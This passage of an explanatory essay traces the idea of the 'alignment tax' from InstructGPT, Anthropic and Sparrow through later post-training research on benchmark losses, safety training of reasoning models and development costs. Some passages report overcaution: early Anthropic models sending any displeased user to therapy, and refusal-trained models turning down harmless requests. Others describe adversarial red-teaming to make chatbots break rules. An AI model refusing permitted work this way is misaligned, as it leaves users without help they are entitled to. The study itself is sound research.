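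The last term was new. P_pretraining is the probability that the current model gives to passages drawn at random from the text that had trained GPT-3. Its logarithm is higher when the model predicts these passages well, so a model that starts to forget what news reports or French sentences look like does worse on this term, even if no customer's prompt contains any. OpenAI set γ, the weight of this term, at 27.8 and used eight passages of old text for every answer the model wrote. The researchers called this method PPO-ptx, after proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, and the pretraining mix ("ptx"). Setting γ to zero gives the ordinary method, whose results are in the "After RLHF" column.

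How well this worked depended on the test. The HellaSwag score ended higher than it started. The SQuADv2 score recovered completely when the model was given examples and mostly when it was not. Translation recovered about 70 to 75% of what it had lost. The DROP score without examples hardly recovered at all, although most of that loss may have come from the earlier step of supervised fine-tuning, after which GPT-3 scored only 15.8. PPO-ptx scored half a point lower than that and 12 points lower than the original GPT-3.

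OpenAI also tried a simpler remedy on its smallest model, which was to raise β, the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Even at 100 times the usual value, the scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell significantly. This is probably because the penalty applies only to answers to customers' prompts, so a model can stay close to its original behavior on those prompts while getting worse at everything else. The size of the regression also depended on when training stopped. When the researchers trained the small model with PPO-ptx for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them.

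The remedy reduced the tax in the benchmark sense but had drawbacks. Training with eight passages per answer took twice as long as training with none. The smallest PPO-ptx model also lost some alignment, since human raters found it slightly less truthful and informative than a GPT-3 of the same size, whereas the ordinary RLHF models had improved in this respect. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that mixing in old text did not remove every regression and might bring back bad behavior that the old text contained.

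### Two costs, one of them called a tax

Ouyang and colleagues called the regressions "an example of" an alignment tax, which implies there could be others. They wanted to avoid such a tax because it encourages people to use "models that are unaligned but more capable" for those tasks. They added that developers might not adopt a technique with a high tax, which would create an incentive to leave future highly capable systems unaligned. This is nearly the same as Christiano's argument about competition, and it explains why people working on safety should care about a score on SQuADv2.

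But the paper deals with the money and computing separately. In a list of lessons for alignment research, the researchers say that making a model more aligned costs little compared with pretraining. They give the computing in petaflop/s-days, each of which is a day's work for a machine doing a thousand trillion calculations a second:

| Training | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's training |
|---|---|---|
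| GPT-3 | 3,640 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.9 | 0.13% |
| RLHF with pretraining text mixed in | 60 | 1.65% |
| Both kinds of fine-tuning | 64.9 | 1.8% |

If training time also doubled for the largest model, about half of the 60 petaflop/s-days was used to protect the test scores. The total excludes the reward model, experimental runs and the pay of about 40 contractors, though the researchers said that their data and experiments together also cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did.

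Christiano's 2017 standard for a competitive method concerned this kind of share and whether it would fall as systems grew. His 2019 description of the tax could have covered both the 1.8% and the lost translation scores. The InstructGPT paper presents them as two separate lessons, and only the lesson about scores uses the word "tax". The researchers concluded that RLHF was a "low-tax alignment technique". This fairly described the scores, but it did not measure the cost of aligning a system well enough to trust it with more than answering customers' prompts.

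### Losses for small models, gains for large ones

A month later, Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported a result that seemed to go further. It replaced the previous year's prompt with RLHF. Aligned now meant helpful and harmless. The researchers left honesty mostly aside, because they expected other methods to teach it better, and let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmless. The crowdworkers talked to a model that offered two replies at each turn. In some conversations they asked for help and chose the better reply. In others they tried to provoke the model, for example by asking it to help plan a bank robbery, and chose the more harmful reply, so that training could steer the model away from it.

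The baseline was again the base model of the same size. The tests were MMLU, Lambada, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA, TriviaQA and the easy and hard versions of ARC, which mostly cover general knowledge, school science and common sense. Small models scored lower on a wide variety of tests, which Bai and colleagues called "severe" alignment taxes. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters improved on every test except TriviaQA when the prompt included no solved examples, and did about as well as their base models when it included some. The researchers called these gains "alignment bonuses". They also found that RLHF improved the coding of models already given extra training in Python, though none of the feedback was about code.

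The bonus disappeared once both models saw examples. Without examples, a base model may not treat a question as something to answer, whereas RLHF trains a model to do so. A few examples make the task clear to a base model too, so the bonus probably came more from the assistant's readiness to do the task than from any new knowledge or skill. Bai and colleagues suggested that the coding models had improved because they had become better at following instructions. A customer would still value that improvement, and some writers have since used the result to argue that the benefits of alignment make up for its drawbacks.

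Size alone can't explain why Anthropic's large models gained while OpenAI's lost. OpenAI's largest model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's. Without the old text mixed in, it still lost nearly four points on HellaSwag, a test on which Anthropic's large models improved. The companies' methods also differed. OpenAI first fine-tuned its models on answers that people had written, and Anthropic did not. OpenAI scored HellaSwag by which continuation the model gave the highest probability, whereas Anthropic listed the options in the question. Bai and colleagues observed that listing the options tends to raise the scores of large models and lower those of small ones, which can make progress with size look more sudden than it is. Most of OpenAI's other big losses were on tests that Anthropic did not use, such as translation.

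They gave two more reasons for caution. All the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, so it may have suited large models better. Reinforcement learning also narrows the range of things a model is likely to write, so a test with a rigid format may include only answers the model would never give. This second problem could make a tax look larger than it is. For example, an assistant that replies to a SQuADv2 question with a friendly full sentence may be right and still lose marks for the extra words.

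Anthropic's researchers did find a drawback, though they didn't call it a tax. Earlier in the project, many of their models had learned to give the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever the users expressed any displeasure. This "greatly limited" the models' usefulness. The problem came partly from the data, because refusing is an easy way to avoid harm and crowdworkers had chosen the more harmful reply, which showed the models what not to say but never what a good answer looked like. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more prompts that asked for help. They also found that a reward model trained only on helpfulness did worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa, although larger models performed better when trained on a mixture of the two.

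A model that sends every unhappy user to a therapist could score as well on MMLU as before. Its developer could still lose most of its customers to a less scrupulous rival, which is the kind of loss that worried Christiano. Bai and colleagues counted helpfulness as half of alignment, so they treated the lost helpfulness as a conflict within alignment rather than part of the alignment tax. This helps explain how they could report "essentially no cost to performance" in the same paper.

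Their conclusion still compared aligned models with unaligned rivals. They wrote that aligned models were likely to be easier to use and deploy, so there was little reason to deploy a model without alignment training. They also warned that extrapolating from the results for small models could be misleading. Extrapolating from their larger models could be misleading too, since a gain at 52 billion parameters does not guarantee one for a much larger model that needs much stricter training.

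### Sparrow and a different starting point

In September 2022, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at DeepMind presented Sparrow in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*. Sparrow was a chatbot that answered factual questions and could search the web and quote what it found. The team wanted it to be helpful, correct and harmless. They took these aims from Askell's group but replaced "honest" with "correct" because their methods did not address honesty directly. They broke the aims into 23 rules, such as not making threats, not offering financial advice and not claiming to have feelings. Some people tried to make the chatbot break a particular rule, while others chose the best of several replies. One reward model learned to predict which replies people would prefer, and another whether a reply broke a rule.

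In 2022, DeepMind compared Sparrow with a baseline made up of its 70-billion-parameter language model Chinchilla and a handwritten prompt that showed an agent behaving well in conversation. Askell and colleagues at Anthropic had tested nearly the same setup in 2021, but as the aligned system rather than the baseline. DeepMind's comparison therefore leaves out any loss that the prompt causes.

Glaese and colleagues showed the conflict between usefulness and safety more openly than the other groups, by plotting how often people preferred a model's replies against how often people could make it break a rule. A chatbot that always said "I can't answer that" would be perfectly harmless but not very useful. Training only for people's preferences made the replies much more popular but also led to more broken rules. Adding the rules and hostile conversations to the training reduced the violations,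 and people still clearly preferred the result to the baseline. The final model, Sparrow, broke the targeted rule in 8% of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so.

DeepMind also checked whether Sparrow answered questions worse than GopherCite, an earlier and larger DeepMind system that could not hold a conversation. Raters judged 54% of Sparrow's answers and 59% of GopherCite's to be plausible and supported by the evidence given, but with only 121 answers from each system, the difference is well within the margin of error. When raters compared the answers directly, they preferred Sparrow's 63% of the time. These results are good evidence that Sparrow was no worse than GopherCite, but weaker evidence about an alignment tax, because GopherCite was not an unaligned version of Sparrow.

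Some of Sparrow's good behavior also required more computing for every reply. The best version wrote eight answers, four of them after searching the web, scored them all and showed the user only the highest-scoring one. DeepMind's researchers described this as expensive. Much of the extra computing made the answers more popular as well as safer, so only part of it can be attributed to safety. But a rival could avoid all of it by showing the first answer its model produced.

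Reinforcement learning also made Sparrow's answers more stereotyped in one test. On questions about people from different social groups, it roughly doubled a measure of stereotyped answers, from 0.05 to 0.10 on a scale where 0 means an even balance and 1 means that every such answer follows the stereotype. The increase appeared on questions that gave too little information for a definite answer, and much of it seems to have come from the trained model being less willing to say that it didn't know. If harmlessness includes avoiding stereotypes, training made Sparrow less aligned in this respect, and a test of general ability would not have shown it.

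### How the name traveled without its source

The people who wrote these papers were familiar with the older idea. Christiano co-wrote the InstructGPT paper through work he did at OpenAI before leaving in 2021, and its front page lists him at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit he founded. Amanda Askell also worked on InstructGPT before moving to Anthropic, where she was first author of the paper about the 14 conversations. In that paper, she and her co-authors thanked Christiano for discussions and Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT project, for comments on a draft. In 2017 Christiano and Leike had written one of the founding papers on learning from human preferences. Their co-authors included Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who both later worked on the two Anthropic papers.

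Christiano himself co-authored a paper that used "alignment tax" to mean lower test scores, so the new usage did not come from machine-learning researchers misunderstanding the phrase. He and his colleagues had been looking for alignment methods that would remain competitive, and in 2022 a score on a reading test was one of the few signs of competitiveness they could measure.

Neither Askell and colleagues nor Ouyang and colleagues give a source for "alignment tax". Both reference lists include technical papers by Christiano, but not his 2019 talk. The papers cite each other, however. OpenAI's researchers credited Askell's group with the helpful, honest and harmless formula, Anthropic's second paper, by Bai and colleagues, compared its methods with InstructGPT's, and DeepMind's paper cited all three. By April 2022 the term was familiar enough that Bai and colleagues could use it without giving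 a source, when they remarked that Google's researchers had not explored whether training LaMDA, a chatbot, imposed an "alignment tax" on its capabilities.

Machine learning researchers who later wanted to cite a source for the term could choose from well-known papers that treated the tax as something to measure with a benchmark. A reader who traced those papers' citations back would not reach the talk or Yudkowsky's estimate of two more years. Some policy writers, such as Jensen and colleagues, still credited Christiano.

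## The second meaning in post-training research: forgetting, baselines and remedies

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) cited OpenAI and Anthropic for the term "alignment tax" and used it to mean the abilities a model forgets during RLHF. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) named Askell's group at Anthropic as the first to study the tax.

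In this research, the tax on a particular test is a subtraction:

tax on test T = baseline's score on T − aligned model's score on T

Some newer definitions rule out a negative tax. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts only losses, so a model that improves has a tax of zero. That suits engineers who just want to prevent damage, but it biases averages upward. Suppose safety training has no effect, and random noise raises the measured score by 1 point in half of all experiments and lowers it by 1 point in the other half. Plain subtraction gives an average tax of zero, while counting only losses gives 0.5 points.

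*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the safety tax as safety fine-tuning that "will inevitably sacrifice model general performance". This definition assumes the loss is inevitable, but researchers should test that by experiment.

### Why scores fall

The usual explanation for the lost benchmark scores is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier skills when a network trains further on different data. A language model uses the same parameters for French, arithmetic and politeness. Training on conversations adjusts those parameters to raise the reward, and the reward doesn't fall if the model also gets worse at French. Lin and colleagues treat the whole alignment tax as a case of forgetting.

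The narrowing of a model's answers, which Anthropic's researchers had noticed in 2022, is another possible cause. Any probability that training adds to some answers must come from others. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* tracked this shift in a small model during DPO. More than 96% of the growth in the gap between preferred and rejected answers came from the rejected ones becoming less likely, while the probability of the preferred ones hardly changed. A correct answer that resembles the rejected text could also become less likely, though the study did not establish that this caused the model's losses.

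Sometimes a model keeps the skill and only the format of its answers changes. In the same study, the model had to extract details such as a section number from financial filings. Partway through training, its accuracy was 61.6% under exact-match scoring and 98.8% when "1" was also accepted for "Item 1". Almost all of the apparent drop was therefore due to the exact-match requirement. The strict score is still useful, because a customer's software might also reject "1".

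Refusals can also lower scores. A model trained to turn down dangerous requests may turn down harmless ones too, and it gets no marks for a mathematics problem it won't attempt. Lin and colleagues saw something similar when they trained with PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT. Their models would suddenly refuse to answer or reply in incomplete sentences, and the researchers had to restart from an earlier version. These failures came from a breakdown in training, not from caution, but they would also score zero on a benchmark.

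The remedy depends on which of these happened. More lenient scoring removes a loss that comes from format. A clearer question or a few solved examples may bring back a skill that the model has stopped using by default. A skill that the model has forgotten needs more training or a return to the old parameters.

### Averaging the model before and after RLHF

Lin and colleagues wanted to know which remedy preserved the most skill with the least loss of reward. They worked mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, a small model whose training text is public. They fine-tuned it on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, then trained it on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless replies. In their main method, the model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts and was trained on the answer to each prompt that a reward model scored highest. The process was then repeated with new prompts.

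The tests covered common sense and exam questions (ARC, RACE and PIQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP) and translation from French. As the reward rose, reading comprehension and translation kept getting worse. The common-sense scores rose at first and then fell, so stopping training early would have shown a gain on them.

The researchers tried stopping early, penalizing changes to the parameters, penalizing changes to the model's predictions, and restricting training to small added matrices. All of these reduced the tax, but they also reduced the reward. The best compromise came from model averaging, which needs no further training. It takes each parameter of the SFT model, θ₀, and the same parameter after RLHF, θ, and picks a point between them:

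averaged parameter = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × θ

Averaging sets each parameter between its value in the SFT model (α = 0) and its value in the RLHF model (α = 1). If a parameter was 0.50 before RLHF and 0.90 after it, an α of 0.2 gives 0.58. For a given reward, averaging preserved more of the old skills than nearly all the other methods did.

They also compared averaging with mixing some of the model's original training text into alignment training, as OpenAI had done with PPO-ptx. Even with four times as much original text as alignment data, mixing beat averaging only on reading comprehension and did worse on common sense and translation. The likely reason is that the sample was well under 1% of the original 1.2 trillion tokens, so many skills would hardly have appeared in it.

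It is less clear why averaging works so well. Lin and colleagues suggest that the two models rely on partly different clues, and that an average is less likely to fail because it can use both. Averaging should help most in the layers where the old and new tasks have most in common, which are probably the early ones, where the model represents basic features of words. They proved a result of this kind only for a much simpler classifier. But when they averaged just the early layers of OpenLLaMA, both the reward and the old test scores improved, as the theory predicts.

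That led them to a refined version in which the early, middle and late layers each have their own α. They applied it to two larger public models that other developers had already aligned with DPO:

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 | Reading | Common sense | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | 8.10% | 37.47 | 66.34 | 36.55 |
| Same model, averaged | 9.32% | 38.93 | 66.55 | 37.23 |
| Zephyr-7B-Gemma | 11.3% | 41.15 | 66.3 | 38.09 |
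| Same model, averaged | 11.5% | 42.45 | 66.4 | 38.71 |

Every figure improved, but none by more than 1.5 points. Without the SFT models' scores, the comparison can't show how much of the tax remained, and Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they had not eliminated it. They recommended an α of 0.2, at which they found no loss of alignment. By their formula, a model with that setting has moved only a fifth of the way from the SFT model to the RLHF model. It would be surprising if it were as well aligned as the RLHF model, and the claim is hard to reconcile with their finding that the remedies lowered the reward.

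### How the baseline can change the sign

The "before" model in this study is the SFT model, so the tax leaves out whatever SFT did to the base model. With invented scores, that choice can turn a loss into a gain or a gain into a loss:

| Test | Base model | After SFT | After RLHF | Tax against base model | Tax against SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 60 | 52 | 55 | 5 | −3 |
| Answering questions | 40 | 58 | 55 | −15 | 3 |

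In the first row, SFT makes the model worse at translation and RLHF recovers part of the loss. In the second, SFT teaches the model to answer questions and RLHF makes it slightly worse at it. Compared with the base model, the RLHF model therefore shows a tax on translation and a gain on question answering, but compared with the SFT model, it shows the reverse.

In OpenAI's figures for InstructGPT, the tax on DROP without solved examples after ordinary RLHF is 14.4 points against GPT-3 but only 2.7 against the SFT model, so the baseline that Lin and colleagues chose would have captured less than a fifth of the loss. Their choice makes sense for a developer who already has an SFT model and is deciding whether to add RLHF, but it doesn't measure how much performance was lost in turning the base model into an assistant.

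### One model at five settings

Even with a fixed baseline, the tax depends on the test. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, built a model with an adjustable degree of alignment, which makes this easy to see. They started with an SFT model and added a copy of its lowest layer. They trained only the copy, using DPO on data that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. The finished model processes text twice, once with the trained copy and once without it. Each pass gives every possible next word a score, and a setting called λ (lambda) determines how the model combines the two:

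combined score = (1 − λ) × score without the copy + λ × score with the copy

Suppose a word scores 1.0 without the trained copy and 1.5 with it. At a λ of 0, the combined score is 1.0, and the model behaves like the SFT model. At a λ of 1, the score is 1.5, the full effect of the preference training. At a λ of 2, the score is 2.0, which doubles that effect. Setting λ to 2 roughly imitates preference training with half the usual penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

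The researchers tested a version of Qwen2.5-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and CMMLU is a Chinese counterpart of MMLU. They measured alignment with Arena-Hard, in which another language model judges how often the model's answers beat those of a reference model.

| λ | GSM8K | MMLU | CMMLU | TruthfulQA | Arena-Hard wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
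| 0 | 82.22 | 71.39 | 81.84 | 56.37 | 8.3% |
| 0.5 | 77.75 | 70.80 | 81.53 | 57.26 | 30.5% |
| 1 | 72.71 | 70.37 | 81.28 | 58.44 | 45.1% |
| 1.5 | 68.99 | 70.03 | 80.94 | 59.59 | 50.8% |
| 2 | 65.50 | 69.31 | 80.49 | 61.05 | 50.3% |

At a λ of 2, the tax is 16.72 points on GSM8K, 2.08 on MMLU and 1.35 on CMMLU. On TruthfulQA it is −4.68, meaning the score rose, presumably because the preference data rewarded honesty. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning declines "slightly" as alignment improves. That is fair for MMLU, but on GSM8K the model's errors rose from about 18 problems in 100 to about 34. The last increase in λ, from 1.5 to 2, accounted for 3.5 of the points lost on GSM8K and did not win the model any more comparisons on Arena-Hard.

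The same recipe gave different results on Meta's Llama3.1-8B. Its MMLU score barely moved. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, rose from 57.01 to 60.65 at the normal λ of 1, which amounts to a negative tax. The tax became positive at the extreme λ of 2, where the score fell to 54.74.

Qwen also got worse at answering follow-up questions. On a two-question test, its score for the first answer rose from 7.43 out of 10 to 8.51 as λ went from 0 to 2, but its score for the follow-up fell from 7.01 to 5.58. In one case, the model solved a puzzle about colored cars parked in a row. When it was then asked to list the car colors from last to first, it listed popular car colors instead. It gave the right order once the researchers added "According to the above passage" to the request, so it could still work out the answer.

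Zhu and colleagues blame the preference data, which contained only single questions and answers. When they trained the SFT model further on longer conversations before the preference training, the second-answer score at a λ of 2 was 7.06. They could also lower λ for the follow-up question alone. Much of this tax seems to have come from a gap in the data, which a developer could fill without making the model less aligned.

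### Training reasoning models to refuse

The preference data in these experiments mostly trained models to give answers that people liked. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models specifically to refuse harmful requests. They used reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Their main example was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training Qwen-32B-instruct, an ordinary assistant, on worked solutions.

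The researchers compared training on two sets of 1,000 harmful questions with model answers. In one, which they called DirectRefusal, the answers had a short, fixed piece of "thinking" followed by a refusal. The other, from an earlier project called SafeChain, had answers with long chains of reasoning. Each training run took 15 minutes or less on eight graphics processors. The researchers then asked the models 1,000 new harmful questions and used another model to judge the answers. They measured reasoning with the mathematics competition AIME24, the science test GPQA and the mathematics problem set MATH500.

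| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B (after reasoning training) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much better at mathematics but also much more likely to help with harmful requests. DirectRefusal almost eliminated the harmful answers but lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.91 points, more than reasoning training had added. SafeChain halved the harmful answers and lowered the score by 7.09 points. The SafeChain model still scored 15.55 points higher than Qwen-32B-instruct, so a paper using that baseline could have reported a large negative tax by attributing the gains from reasoning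 training to safety training.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. Their results on two other models complicate this conclusion. With SafeChain, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek lost only 1.01 points on GPQA, while its share of harmful answers fell from 50.7% to 42.1%. The researchers suspected that the loss was small because a related DeepSeek model had generated the SafeChain answers, so their style was already familiar. The third model, LIMO, lost 8.08 points on GPQA, and its share of harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

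The measure of harm is also debatable. One of the "harmful" questions was what the f-word is in Spanish. The original reasoning model worked out the answer, which Huang and colleagues count as a violation. The SafeChain version neither refused nor found the right word. Many people would see no harm in the question, and a model that refused to answer would score as safer while being less useful.

The large loss with DirectRefusal may have come from a habit of refusing, a habit of thinking too briefly, or both, and the scores alone don't show which. Short thinking text may not be harmful in itself, since *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* cites a study in which shorter reasoning in the safety data gave a better balance between safety and reasoning. DirectRefusal also used the same thinking text in every example, and a model trained on the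 same few sentences 1,000 times may learn to skip thinking altogether.

Researchers have since tried to prevent such losses by choosing the safety data more carefully or by freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning. The 2025 survey of trustworthiness in reasoning found that the methods it reviewed still left a small loss. In November 2026, Sun and colleagues reported making models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters safer and less prone to needless refusals, without reducing their general reasoning ability.

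Their method trains on safety and reasoning together. At each step, it calculates the change to the parameters that would most improve safety, s, and the change that would most improve reasoning, r. Multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results gives their dot product, which is negative if the changes conflict. For a small step,

reasoning lost to the safety change ≈ −(step size) × (s · r)

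In a model with two parameters, s might be (1, −1) and r might be (0, 1). Their dot product is −1, so the safety change would damage reasoning. The method removes the part of s that works against r, which leaves (1, 0). The first parameter still gets its safety change, but the second no longer moves in the direction that damages reasoning.

This weakens the safety training. To limit that effect, Sun and colleagues select the reasoning problems that conflict with it least. But safety training is most likely to reduce performance on the problems they leave out, so the method gives the least protection against the most likely losses. It also protects only the kinds of problem in the training data, and that protection is approximate because the formula holds only for very small steps.

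Their paper also uses two baselines. It measures the overall tax against the model before safety training, but at each step it compares the result with a model trained on reasoning alone. Suppose a model scores 60 at the start and 62 after combined safety and reasoning training, but would have scored 65 after reasoning training alone. The tax is zero by the overall definition and 3 by the other comparison. The second figure better measures the performance lost to safety training, because a developer who skipped safety training would presumably still have trained the model on reasoning.

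### A wider range of losses in 2026

By 2026, researchers were also applying "alignment tax" to losses that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, extended the idea from performance to values. They drew on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten broad kinds of human values, such as security, power and hedonism. They generated 29,568 combinations of a social situation, a value and an action, set in 12 countries. Models rated the actions on a five-point scale before and after an attempt to strengthen or weaken one value.

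Here the tax is a loss of independence between values. If an attempt to make a model care more about security also shifts its judgments about conformity in the same situations, the tax is higher. Chen and Shen count this as a tax whether the side effect is good or bad, because the developer has less precise control. By this measure, training that made a model both kinder and more honest could have a high tax, even though few developers would object to either change.

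They tested four models by giving them examples in the prompt, and trained one of them, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with SFT and DPO. With DPO, two versions of Qwen from different points in training had reduced the value placed on power by similar amounts (0.120 and 0.109), but one had a tax of 0.126 and the other 0.158. This supports the claim that equally successful interventions can have different side effects. The prompting results support it less well. The change in the target value ranged from −0.18, a move in the wrong direction, to 0.83, while the tax stayed between 0.09 and 0.15. If the tax is about the same whether the intervention works or backfires, much of it may be background correlation that has little to do with alignment.

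*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, March 2026) applied the term to a loss of variety in a model's answers. Liu asked an aligned model each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA ten times and grouped answers with similar wording. For 40% of the questions, all ten answers fell into one group. Grouping answers by a numerical comparison of their meanings raised the figure to 79%, so the size of the effect depends heavily on what counts as the same answer.

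To check whether alignment was responsible, Liu compared the base and assistant versions of Qwen3-14B. The base model gave ten matching answers to 1.0% of questions, while the assistant did so for 28.5%. Liu could test each training stage in another family of models, where the figure was 0.0% for the base model, 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. For Tülu 3, whose training also included DPO, it was only 0.5%. Preference training seems to be the main cause, but some training recipes largely avoid the effect.

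A model that always gives the same correct answer is not obviously worse than one that varies. Liu is concerned because developers use variation to detect when a model is unsure. They ask the same question several times and distrust the answers if they disagree. On questions where all ten answers match, this method is no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The alignment tax here is that a way of checking the model becomes less useful, which could happen without any drop in its TruthfulQA score.

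Even when a model repeats one answer, its probabilities for individual words can still reveal some of its uncertainty. On school mathematics problems, Liu used these probabilities to select the half of the answers in which the model was most confident. Accuracy was 93.2% on that half and 84.4% overall. On TruthfulQA, the same signal was only slightly better than chance.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, from November 2026, also studied lost skills but had little to do with safety. It used Qwen3.5-4B, a small model already trained on several tasks involving company filings. The preference training used 647 pairs of answers. In 447, the preferred answer was a long, detailed analysis and the rejected one was a shorter version without the figures and dates. The other 200 taught the model to choose the right software tool, and none of the 647 pairs concerned harmful requests.

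The baseline was the SFT model, and each task had 160 test questions. Accuracy fell most in routing, by about 30 points from 93.75%. In this task, the model had to reply with one of five fixed labels for the type of question. Labels that didn't exist, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", made up almost 20% of its replies midway through training and about 11% at the end. The share of replies with a real but wrong label kept growing and reached about 26%. Unlike "Item 1", these answers would still have been wrong under more tolerant marking. Training the model to prefer long analyses may have interfered with a task that requires a two- or three-word reply, but three tasks are too few to confirm this.

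Eight training runs used the same data and settings and differed only in their random numbers. Final accuracy on routing ranged from 48.8% to 76.9%, so a researcher who did only one run could have measured an alignment tax as low as 17 points or as high as 45 on this task, against this baseline.

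## Costs that test scores do not record: money, delay and withheld products

The InstructGPT paper reported the model's lost scores and its training bill as separate lessons and called only the scores a tax. Jan Leike later put both under one name. Leike (2022), in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, defined an alignment tax as any extra cost of aligning an AI system, and divided it into three:

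- A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline.
- A development tax is the effort and money that go into alignment, such as researchers' time, computing, and pay for the people who write and compare answers.
- A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a pretrained model into one that is aligned enough to release.

Leike's general definition is close to the cost-of-safety sense, and a fall in benchmark scores is one way to measure the performance tax, so his scheme covers both meanings. Its three parts closely match Kokotajlo's three kinds of competitiveness.

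Leike thought each of these taxes would deter developers from aligning their models even if they had no rivals, and that competition would make this worse. Customers value a less capable model less, high development costs discourage investment, and every day of delay loses revenue from people who would have paid to use the unaligned model.

### What InstructGPT cost in money and months

Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost about 5 to 20% as much as developing GPT-3, an estimate he called "pretty rough". Fine-tuning InstructGPT took only 1.8% as much computing as training GPT-3. If his guess is right, most of the money went on things other than this computing, such as writing the software for RLHF, hiring and managing contractors, and paying researchers.

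Most of this cost does not depend on the size of the model, so its share of the total should fall as models become more expensive, as Christiano had wanted. Leike doubted that the share would fall so neatly in practice, because a company with a more expensive model has reason to put a larger team on aligning it. But the company may enlarge the team because the product is worth more, in which case the larger budget would not show that alignment had become harder.

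It is also unclear which costs belong in the total. Leike suggested that the work of all alignment researchers could count as a development tax on future human-level AI. If they find a method that works for AI of any ability, the world pays for it only once. He argued that this work should not count toward the tax on today's models, which don't need such a method. A company that funds long-term alignment research could therefore report a high or low development tax for the same product, depending on whether it includes that research.

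Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took about nine months. The team had to complete the training steps in order, and most took several attempts. By the time Leike wrote his post, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" within three months, because it could reuse much of the data and code.

Leike warned against expecting this trend to continue. He thought the same techniques would stop working on more capable models, particularly once models did work that people struggle to evaluate. Developers would then need AI to help evaluate that work, and the tools for this were still in development. The next generation could therefore take longer to align than the last, however efficient the old process had become.

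Safety accounts for only part of either the nine months or the three, because a careless rival would also need most of these steps to make an assistant. The tax relative to that rival is only the extra time OpenAI spent making the assistant safe, which Leike did not estimate.

### Uses that a safety filter removes

OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022 with cautious safety measures that made it harder to use for some legitimate purposes. For example, a filter might reject an illustrator's request for a battlefield scene for a history book because it mentions blood, even if the model could draw it. Leike counts the lost usefulness as a performance tax, since the product did worse at some tasks than it could have without the safety measures.

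A test that rated the quality of DALL·E 2's pictures would miss this loss unless it included requests that the filter rejected. More people adopted the competing generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which had fewer safety measures. Leike pointed out that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. For example, Stable Diffusion was free to download. The case is good evidence that a safety measure can remove legitimate uses, but weak evidence that DALL·E 2's filter drove customers away.

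Leike also noted that benchmarks do not measure gains in usability, such as those that made customers prefer InstructGPT to base models. He treated these gains as a negative performance tax, but added that the comparison left out content restrictions, which might impose a tax too.

### Turning a lost score into extra computing

Lost benchmark points have no obvious price, and 3 points on a mathematics test may be worth much more or much less than 3 points on a reading test. Leike proposed instead measuring the tax as the extra computing the aligned model needs, each time somebody uses it, to match the unaligned model's performance, so a model that needs 50% more has a tax of 50%.

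One way to spend extra computing is "best-of-*n*", in which the model writes *n* answers and the user gets only the best one. Leike gave two examples. In the first, the aligned model always has to write two answers to match the unaligned model's one:

2 − 1 = 1, a tax of 100%

In the second, it needs four answers, but only on 10% of tasks. On the other 90%, one answer is enough:

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 4) − 1 = 0.3, a tax of 30%

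Leike calculated a 40% tax for the second example by multiplying four answers by 10%. A reader pointed out that this counts all four answers as extra, although the unaligned model would have written one of them anyway. The same mistake in the first example would have given a tax of 200%.

Expressing a lost score as the extra computation needed to recover it can make a large loss look more manageable. At the strongest setting that Zhu and colleagues tested, preference training lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on school mathematics from 82.22 to 65.50. Suppose the model could try each problem twice, independently, and a perfect checker picked out any correct answer. It would fail only when both attempts failed, on about 12% of problems (0.345 × 0.345), and would score about 88%. A second attempt doubles the computation and more than recovers the lost score, so under these assumptions the tax is less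 than 100%.

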